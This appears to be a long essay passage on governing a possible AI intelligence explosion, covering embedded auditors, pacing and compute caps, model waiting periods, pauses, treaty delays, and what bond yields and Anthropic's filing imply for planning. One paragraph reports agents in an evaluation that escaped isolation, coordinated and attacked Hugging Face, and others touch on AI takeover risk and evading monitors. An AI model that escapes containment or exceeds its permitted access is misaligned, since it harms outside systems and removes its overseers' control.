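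Leicht doesn't expect voters and politicians to consider measures on that scale until human-level AI is in wide use. By then, AI may have put many office workers out of work, including wealthy and well-connected people. Countries without access to the best AI may be falling behind and wondering whether to strike before their rivals pull further ahead. Officials will be getting alarming news about many problems and will struggle to tell which matter most. He compares the moment to building a dam. Before the Vajont disaster of 1963, Italian engineers faced pressure to ignore early warning signs, and the flood that followed killed thousands of people.

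The argument requires a period, probably of years, in which human-level AI is already disrupting society but superintelligence doesn't yet exist. Leicht says the argument doesn't apply to a rapid intelligence explosion. If a laboratory reached superintelligence before most firms had adopted human-level AI, governments would not have to make their choices amid mass unemployment, but they would also have faced little public pressure to make any.

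Leicht disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse about what to do first. He thinks detailed policies for superintelligence have mostly proved inapplicable, and he would rather soften the effect on jobs, widen access to AI across countries and help officials understand the technology. The outdated compute thresholds are evidence for his view of rules that depend on technical details. But his approach would miss bargains that are possible only before anyone knows who will win. Both sides think governments need to become more capable.

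Leicht may also underestimate what a crisis can make possible. Congress would hardly have passed the rescue laws of 2008 and 2020 in calmer times. A frightened legislature tends to choose among existing plans, so the quality of its decision depends heavily on what people prepared earlier. His argument is still a reason to doubt that a longer interval is always safer. Extending it from two years to four would give a parliament more time to deliberate, but layoffs and international tension might continue for those two extra years before it votes.

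## Proposals to monitor, slow or pause AI development

If institutions can't decide faster, they can still try to learn of danger sooner or to slow AI down. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, Anthropic that month asked AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors.

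By December, Anthropic had given outside evaluators access and delayed training its next model, and OpenAI had twice paused some of its training for a week or two. Both companies acted voluntarily. More ambitious proposals would require such measures by law, halt some research altogether, or use a treaty to delay superintelligence by ten years.

### Auditors inside the companies

The September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* prioritizes visibility into AI companies. Alan Chan and Christoph Winter wrote it with many colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They want governments to supervise the leading companies through auditors who work inside them. Companies would also have to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their AI is improving, how they divide their research spending,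 and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions.

Yearly reports would come too late to warn of rapid changes in AI development. Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. If the company had reported only each January, its January 2026 report would have shown almost no work led by Claude, and outsiders would have learned of the increase in January 2027. An auditor with daily access could have warned of it in the spring of 2026.

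Anthropic has gone furthest in trying this. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and METR then assessed its research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also sets out three figures for the public: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last figure could reveal that a company is moving chips from serving customers to its own research.

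Companies object that openness helps their competitors, and Anthropic gave that reason for redacting most of METR's best evidence. But auditors don't have to publish everything they see, and a regulator could read the full version in confidence. Some figures also show how fast a company is progressing without revealing its methods. Mowshowitz reports that Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's pretraining loss would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

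The auditors' independence is a harder problem. Amodei models them on bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's own staff. But bank supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't remove them for finding something embarrassing. METR works at Anthropic with the company's permission and has acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticizes the company. Auditors would need a similar legal right to stay before the public could rely on them in a serious dispute.

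### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Auditors give governments more warning but don't slow AI development. Someone has to decide, preferably in advance, which findings call for action. Anthropic's warning threshold for this is the point at which AI's contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. In August, METR was less sure than Anthropic that AI had not yet crossed it.

The disagreement is hard to settle because the threshold concerns AI's contribution, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, as in METR's figures, then progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Dividing 1.9 by 1.2 shows that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

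The table repeats the calculation for other values. The 44% figure accounts for Tadepalli's point about extra chips, and 2.8 is the upper end of METR's confidence interval.

| AI's share of the increase | AI's factor at a pace of 1.9 | AI's factor at a pace of 2.8 | Pace at which AI's factor reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 44% | 1.3 | 1.4 | Never |

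In the bottom row, AI never crosses the threshold, however fast progress becomes, because more than half of each increase comes from factors other than AI. A company could therefore be improving its AI at ten times the old pace and still truthfully report that AI had not doubled that pace.

People who agree on all of METR's data could also disagree about whether AI had crossed the threshold if they chose different baselines. Programmers were already using AI before October 2025. If it was already making progress 1.2 times as fast by then, METR's figure of 1.6 puts its full effect at about 1.9 (1.6 × 1.2), very close to the threshold.

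The total pace of progress would make a better trigger for most purposes than AI's share of that progress. It is easier to measure, and a parliament has the same amount of time to react whether the speed comes from AI or from new chips. AI's share is still useful for predicting whether progress will keep accelerating.

It also matters who does the measuring, because a company that must slow down when it reaches two has an incentive to measure slightly less than two. A commenter on a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggested that outside forecasters write the survey that AI companies give their researchers. That would remove some of the companies' discretion. Regulators could also act when the plausible range includes the threshold, rather than wait for the central estimate to pass it. This would cause some false alarms, but waiting another year for more data would use up a third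 of a three-year interval.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without necessarily stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second is a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and about 700 had joined the attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

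Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to prevent such behaviour to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can investigate, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment, which means making AI reliably do what people intend.

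His plan has three steps, which can overlap. Companies first accept embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the idea within hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, and Washington then called it a hoax.

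*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, and the government or licensed testers could block both training and release. Evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would limit how soon a new model could help build its successor and set capability thresholds that a company could cross only if its safety and security had kept up. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the rules.

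### Why training compute is a poor speed limit

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a quantity to cap, and training compute seems the obvious choice. Chips are physical, expensive and fairly easy to count, and companies know roughly how much computation a training run will take before they start it.

A fixed cap on training computation would limit AI capability less each year because algorithms keep improving. If software needs a sixth as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same capability, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after three years a model trained under the cap would match one that takes 216 times as much computation today. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its size every year, and the estimate they relied on could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

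A cap at 10^26 operations would not have restricted most of the Claude models of 2026, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

### Capping loss or capability

Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross the next limit until it had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks loss would be a much better basis for the limits than compute alone, because it captures gains in efficiency.

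But loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, as Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December. Figures for four OpenAI models in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, show the size of the problem. The capability scores are on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
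| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The ten-point difference between the first and last equals about eight months of progress at Anthropic's pace before October 2025.

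Kaplan also warns that companies could change their measured loss by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. A cap on loss would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Lorica adds that a company held at the limit could use the time to find better training methods. When the limit rose, its AI could then improve suddenly instead of gradually.

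A cap on a capability index would cover improvements from every source. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a methodology page, explains that the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of its benchmarks, so it still works when developers retire old tests. Under a cap, however, companies would want low scores and could choose the tests on which their models did worst. They also learn the score once training is complete, later than they learn the training loss. Anthropic therefore prefers a combination of measures covering general capability, AI's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

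Companies measure loss on their own private code, so their numbers aren't comparable. Regulators could compare how quickly each company's loss was falling, but they could not set the same limit for every company until they had a shared test.

### Limiting the compute that goes into research

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest capping the total compute a company uses to make AI more capable. The cap would cover experiments, which a limit on single training runs leaves out. They want tightening the cap to slow progress, and they want a definition of capabilities activities that companies couldn't evade by relabelling their work and that experts could apply without much argument.

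Counting everything a company does as capabilities work would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it would let companies spend their remaining compute on safety and give outsiders access to AI, which spreads power and shows the public what models can do. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because restricting some harmless work does less harm than exempting work that speeds up AI. They would not count activities that use little compute.

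A cap on research compute would have to be tight to slow AI progress much while humans still do the research. In Tadepalli's model of Anthropic, where research compute has an exponent of 0.45, halving the compute for experiments while leaving labour unchanged would slow progress by only 27%. Halving the pace would require cutting that compute by almost 80%. But AIs that do research also need compute. If AI did all the labour and the cap halved that compute as well, progress would slow by half. The cap would therefore have a stronger effect as AI took over the research, which is when governments would most want it to.

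### A waiting period for new models

Amodei proposes a simpler limit on recursive self-improvement, under which a company would have to wait before using a significantly better model to develop its successor. He proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it. During the wait, its staff can still use the model for safety and security work.

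The effect depends on how quickly one generation of AI can produce the next. The table shows how many generations would fit into three years if no work on the successor took place during the wait.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 12 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| 30 days | 37 | 25 | 12 | 9 |
| 10 days | 110 | 46 | 16 | 11 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would hardly matter at today's pace, but it would more than halve the number of AI generations in an intelligence explosion that otherwise produced a new one every ten days. A 60-day wait would limit development to about 18 generations in three years, no matter how good AI became at research. That makes it a sensible safeguard against the most extreme forms of takeoff, with little downside if they never happen.

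The table exaggerates the delay, because people and older models would keep working on the successor. A company might also split one large improvement into many small ones, none of which made a model "significantly" better. Regulators could prevent that by adding up the gains since the last waiting period.

### What slowing down alone has cost Anthropic

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments,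 so Anthropic could drop them.

By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice. The Straits Times attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to pressure from investors. Investors didn't seem alarmed on the day of the announcement, when the company's shares rose about 8%, although the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before.

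Anthropic's broader strategy is to stay at the front and make good practices so attractive to employees and customers that other companies copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate. Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example without being in the lead, though a weaker one. Amodei's case for legislation seems to me stronger than the case for leading by example, since a rival that copied the waiting period could lose its lead to one that didn't.

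### Release controls and the antitrust suit

The American government has focused on when companies may release a model. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

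The episode showed that a government can take a model off the market almost immediately under existing law. But it did little to slow research, because a company can keep using a withdrawn model to build the next one, and may even have more chips to do so with fewer customers to serve. Control over releases helps guard against misuse by outsiders, but to guard against an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, a government would need power over training and internal use, which is why Amodei's outline covers both.

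Companies that try to slow down together face a different legal risk. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and customers could see a joint slowdown as such an agreement. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

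Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption for safety could also be used to hide an agreement to keep prices high or newcomers out. Pachocki's proposal, under which each company adopts limits individually, may carry less legal risk than a joint agreement. A law that limited the speed of development equally for every company would carry even less, because the companies would not need to agree on anything.

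### Christiano's case for stopping until secrets are safe

OpenAI paused some model training twice in 2026. Axios reported on 18 August that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pauses were long enough for OpenAI to make repairs, but they gave governments little extra time.

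Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, argued in an interview with Patel that AI companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if companies do nothing that slows them down.

He argues for keeping the option to stop. He expects that at some point in a rapid intelligence explosion, people will probably be unable to control the systems they are building, and a responsible company would then want to delay. But if a rival could steal the model or the methods behind it, delaying would give the rival the lead, so the company would be under pressure to continue even if its AI was visibly going wrong. Security therefore has to improve before any delay, and stopping early is safer because there is less worth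 stealing.

An obvious objection is that China would catch up during a pause. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. Suppose the lead is nine months and theft of the model would eliminate it. A six-month pause that made theft impossible would leave a certain lead of three months. Without the pause, the expected lead is nine months multiplied by the chance that nobody steals the model, so the pause leaves a larger expected lead only if the chance of theft is above two thirds. For a six-week pause, the threshold is about 15%.

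This makes short pauses for security easy to defend, even for someone who cares only about staying ahead. Defending a long pause requires Christiano's other premise, that a lead is worth little to a company that can't control its own AI. He also has to persuade every leading company, because securing one laboratory achieves little if a thief can steal an equally good model from another.

Amodei thinks a complete halt is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He would rather slow China's AI development through tighter export controls on chips and use some of the resulting lead for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The US and Chinese governments have also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step towards cooperation.

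### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much longer delay. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote in their announcement that it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. They don't expect governments to carry out Plan A as written.

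Under the deal, all AI research becomes public. Each country can see what the others are doing and enforce agreed limits, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The plan also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence in which each side could destroy the other's AI chips. Plan A would leave no research secrets to steal, whereas Christiano wants to protect them from theft.

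Publishing everything is safe only if nobody can secretly gather enough chips to use it. backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure about training compute undermines that assumption. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days. With cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the same result would take about 5,400 chips after one year and 900 after two. Those 900 chips would need little more than one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary building.

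A reply to backslashN points out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the largest may have used more. A treaty that slowed research would also slow gains in efficiency. A secret project would normally need many more chips for experiments than for the final training run, which makes it easier to detect. But under Plan A, the results of those experiments would be public, so a secret project would be harder to detect than it is today. Inspectors would need to find quite small clusters, or governments would have to keep the most efficient methods secret after all.

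Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification tools before negotiating, and to clarify how deterrence would apply during an intelligence explosion so that nobody escalates by accident. Both would be essential to Plan A. If one country mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret project, the threat to destroy chips could lead to war instead of preventing it.

Csaba Tóth, a reader of the announcement, doubts that the plan is politically feasible. It assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem, which few politicians do now. He also thinks it overlooks that the government might take over the AI companies. Voters might like that, and he doubts that a government which believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. But a deal between two governments avoids the vetoes that have held up the UN talks on autonomous weapons,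 and frightened governments have sometimes agreed to things that seemed impossible a year earlier.

### What a delay would cost

Delay also postpones any benefits AI would bring. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save lives on balance. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a one-year delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by more than about 3.7 points.

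On these numbers, someone who puts the total risk at 1% should reject a ten-year delay but might accept a one-year delay if the time was used well. At a risk of 10%, a ten-year delay would have to remove more than a third of the risk to be worthwhile. At 50%, removing a thirteenth would be enough. Much of the disagreement between Amodei, who wants an extra year or two, and the AI Futures Project, which wants ten, may stem from different views of how likely disaster is and how much the later years of a delay would help.

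The assumption that 30 million lives would be lost for each year of delay favors faster development. Drug trials and hospital construction would slow the benefits of superintelligence at first, and people would still have existing AI during a delay. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born, who would lose the most from extinction and comparatively little from a cure that came ten years late.

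## Planning by companies and governments under an uncertain horizon

A company that signs a ten-year lease today doesn't know whether governments will slow AI down, or how fast it would advance if they didn't. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. An organisation's planning horizon is how far ahead it makes commitments that are hard to undo. Almost any such commitment a company or ministry could make would end within Lifland's range.

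After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz proposed a two-part test for plans. A plan is bad if it needs more time than a takeoff in 2027 would leave. It is also bad if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. A ministry that starts a ten-year training programme for AI inspectors fails the first part, and a worker who stops saving for retirement because they expect superintelligence soon fails the second.

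### What an asset is worth if its income might end

Suppose a firm can buy a machine for 100 that earns 25 at the end of each year for six years. Money received later is worth less, so the firm discounts each payment by 8% a year. The six payments are then worth about 116 today, and the purchase makes sense.

Now suppose that each year brings a 20% chance that AI ends the income for good, perhaps because a competitor's AI does the same job for almost nothing. The firm has an 80% chance of receiving the first payment, a 64% chance of the second and only a 26% chance of the sixth. The machine is then worth about 60. The purchase stops being worthwhile once the yearly chance exceeds about 4%, so a firm could cut back on investments like this one without believing that takeoff is imminent.

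Faster growth could reverse the result. AI that might end the machine's income could also make its output much more valuable until then, as it might for a power plant or a chip factory.

| Assumption | Value today |
|---|---|
| Safe income of 25 a year | 116 |
| 20% yearly chance that the income ends | 60 |
| Same risk, but income grows 30% a year while it lasts | 101 |
| Same risk, but income grows 40% a year while it lasts | 122 |

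At 40% growth, the risky machine is worth more than the safe one. Two firms with the same forecast of AI progress could therefore make opposite decisions, depending on whether they own something that AI replaces or something it needs. But most of the value in the bottom row comes from the last few years, and the income has only about a one-in-four chance of lasting that long.

### Waiting, and paying for a way out

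The firm could also wait a year before deciding. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will end the machine's income after the first payment, and that the firm will know within a year whether this will happen. Its expected profit is about 6 if it buys now, but about 13 if it waits and buys only if the income looks safe, even though every payment then arrives a year later.

Waiting is less attractive if the opportunity gets worse in the meantime. If the machine costs 110 next year, waiting is worth less than 5 and the firm should buy now. This is usual for anything scarce, such as a grid connection or a place in a chip factory's order book. Waiting also helps only if the firm will learn something, and another ambiguous assessment from METR would not be enough.

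Firms can also pay for flexibility. An office might cost 10 a year on a six-year lease, or 12 a year on a lease the firm can end each year. Over six years the flexible lease costs 72 instead of 60, but if the firm needs the office for only one year, it costs 12 instead of 60. If those are the only two possibilities, the flexible lease is cheaper on average when the chance of leaving after one year is above 20%.

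AI companies use such terms on a far larger scale. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, under a contract that runs to May 2029 and could be worth $45 billion. According to the investor site inter.capital, either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion at any time. But SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, can also use the clause. If AI research suddenly accelerated, SpaceX might want its chips back just when Anthropic needed them most.

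### Why expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates

If investors expected a takeoff soon, their expectations should show up in the price of borrowing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + θg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ measures how much people prefer having things now rather than later, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge higher interest rates.

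With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, close to the normal level in rich countries. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, gives a rate of 31%. AI that might kill everyone would also raise the rate, because people have less reason to save money they may not live to spend. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to ρ.

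An unusual strength of the argument is that the predicted change is in the same direction whether AI goes well or badly. Share prices could move either way. They would rise with expected profits but fall if investors feared extinction, expected governments to seize the companies or discounted future profits at a higher rate. A rise in the discount rate from 8% to 31% would alone reduce the value of the machine whose income grows 40% a year from 122 to 64.

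### What bond markets show now

The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields directly measure real interest rates. The 10-year real yield was 2.92% on 16 November 2026, up from 2.63% ten days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). In August, the government sold 30-year bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, which Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) describes as the highest in nearly 25 years.

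These yields are far below 31%, but investors may still take a takeoff seriously. Suppose the real rate is normally 2% and investors see some chance that in five years growth will jump to 30% a year. A bond that pays 100 in ten years is worth 82 today if the jump never comes, but only 23 if it does, because its owner will be rich by the time it pays. The bond's price is the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities.

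| Chance of explosive growth in five years | 10-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 15.6% |

In this example, a yield of 2.92% corresponds to a chance of about 12%. But this estimate depends heavily on the normal rate, which nobody can observe. If that rate were 2.5%, the chance would be about 6%, and if it were 1%, about 24%. Bond yields seem to be good evidence that investors as a group don't expect explosive growth within a few years, but a planner can't use them to determine whether investors put the chance at one in 20 or one in five.

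The recent rise in yields may also have nothing to do with AI. Tipswatch attributes most of the 2026 increase to an inflation shock. But a Reuters columnist thinks bond markets may finally be adjusting to the huge sums companies plan to invest in AI, and quotes the argument in a Barclays study that higher productivity and heavy investment point to higher real rates.

### Yields that fell on good news about AI

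One way to separate AI from other causes is to measure how yields move when news about AI arrives. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tried this for the long-run real rate in the United States, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Their estimates of the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around AI model releases. If AI had caused the rise, most of it should have happened in those periods. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and most of it remains unexplained.

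Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the same pattern around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. They sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier or later around the same time. Long-term yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but barely moved around the other 13.

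This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predict. Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points respectively, which Andrews and Farboodi find surprisingly large. They discuss other explanations. AI may enrich shareholders while bond buyers worry about their wages. Wealthy households save more of what they gain, and some of their savings go into bonds. Growth might also make government debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear response.

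The yields suggest that investors think AI will matter well beyond the technology industry. But a planner could not tell from a fall in yields alone whether investors had become more or less confident about growth.

### Other reasons to doubt forecasts read from prices

Uncertainty can push rates down even when expected growth rises, because people save more to protect against bad outcomes. In the version of the formula that allows for this, the rate falls by half of θ² times the variance of growth. If θ is 2, a three-point rise in expected growth should raise the rate by six points. But if people also come to think growth could be 17 points higher or lower than expected, the two effects cancel.

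Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The formula assumes that people gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer, which may not hold if growth brings new products. A dollar may be worth more in a year when it can buy a cure for ageing than it is today, however rich its owner has become. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep rates low in this way. They also accept that rates could stay low if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, since growth that lifts everyone equally wouldn't change how much those people save.

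The link between growth and interest rates is also loose in practice. In data from many countries, Chow and colleagues find that real rates rise with expected growth, with θ averaging about 0.5. At that value, growth of 30% would mean a real rate of about 16%. But changes in expected growth explain only 1–10% of the changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues reply that growth on the scale of transformative AI would outweigh all other influences. That is reasonable if investors are nearly certain such growth is coming, but much less so if they give it a 10% chance.

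Investors may be wrong. When rates were lower, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before, so the second possibility is hard to dismiss. An organisation that thinks markets are underestimating transformative AI should borrow at long-term fixed rates while they are still around 3% after inflation, provided it can keep up the payments if the takeoff comes late.

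### Anthropic's filing as a plan

Anthropic had to describe its plans in unusual detail when it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company had $131 billion on hand, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. If, hypothetically, the payments were spread evenly over eight years, they would come to $100 billion a year, and the cash on hand would cover about 16 months.

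Anthropic therefore has to earn most of the money it owes from future customers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers can leave at any time. The company has payments due over several years but can predict its revenue perhaps only a month ahead.

This would be reckless for an insurer or a car maker. It makes more sense for a company that expects AI to improve quickly, because computing power would then be scarce and valuable, even if today's customers left. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The plan could survive a takeoff in 2028. It would be harder to sustain if AI got only slightly better for a few years and cheaper competitors caught up.

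Shareholders may accept that risk more readily than others should. They can lose only what they paid, so a plan that makes them very rich in a fast takeoff and bankrupts the company in a slow one may look attractive. A utility that builds a power plant for the company would not share in those gains, and neither would a town that lends money for roads and water pipes.

Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. No investor can hedge against that, because no contract pays out after extinction. The warning may protect the company in a lawsuit, but it gives investors little reason to change what they pay for a share. Investors can therefore rationally accept a commercial plan that ignores the worst outcome, which is one reason governments can't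 leave this risk to the market.

### Who lends money for a data centre

Lenders care about the planning horizon even more than owners do, because they don't share in the profits if AI does better than expected. If the owner borrows the full price of the machine that costs 100 and earns 25 a year, a six-year loan at 8% interest requires payments of about 22 a year, which the income covers. A nervous lender might want the money back in three years, but then the payments would be about 39 a year, more than the machine earns.

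Suppose the lender instead agrees to six years but sees a 20% chance each year that the borrower fails and repays nothing more. The lender then has to charge 35% interest to earn 8% on average, and the payments rise to 42 a year, which is more than any ordinary project could afford.

This favours companies that can repay from some other business. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, and Google could repay investors from advertising if demand for AI disappointed. Companies without such income can lease chips instead of buying them. Before the filing became public, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentioned a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that would not appear on the company's balance sheet. A lease moves some of the risk that the chips will lose their value early to whoever owns them, and a pension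 fund that buys into such a deal may not realise how much it is betting on AI.

### The fall in AI shares

On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. 24/7 Wall St. calculated that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

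Share prices fell even as METR's assessment was leading forecasters to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The fall shows that share prices are a poor guide to the speed of AI progress, and it fits the view that investors were unsure who would profit and when.

Higher interest rates explain at most part of it. The discount rate would have to rise from 8% to about 11% to cut the present value of profits ten years away by a quarter. The 10-year real yield rose by about 0.3 percentage points in the ten days to 16 November, which would lower that present value by less than 3%.

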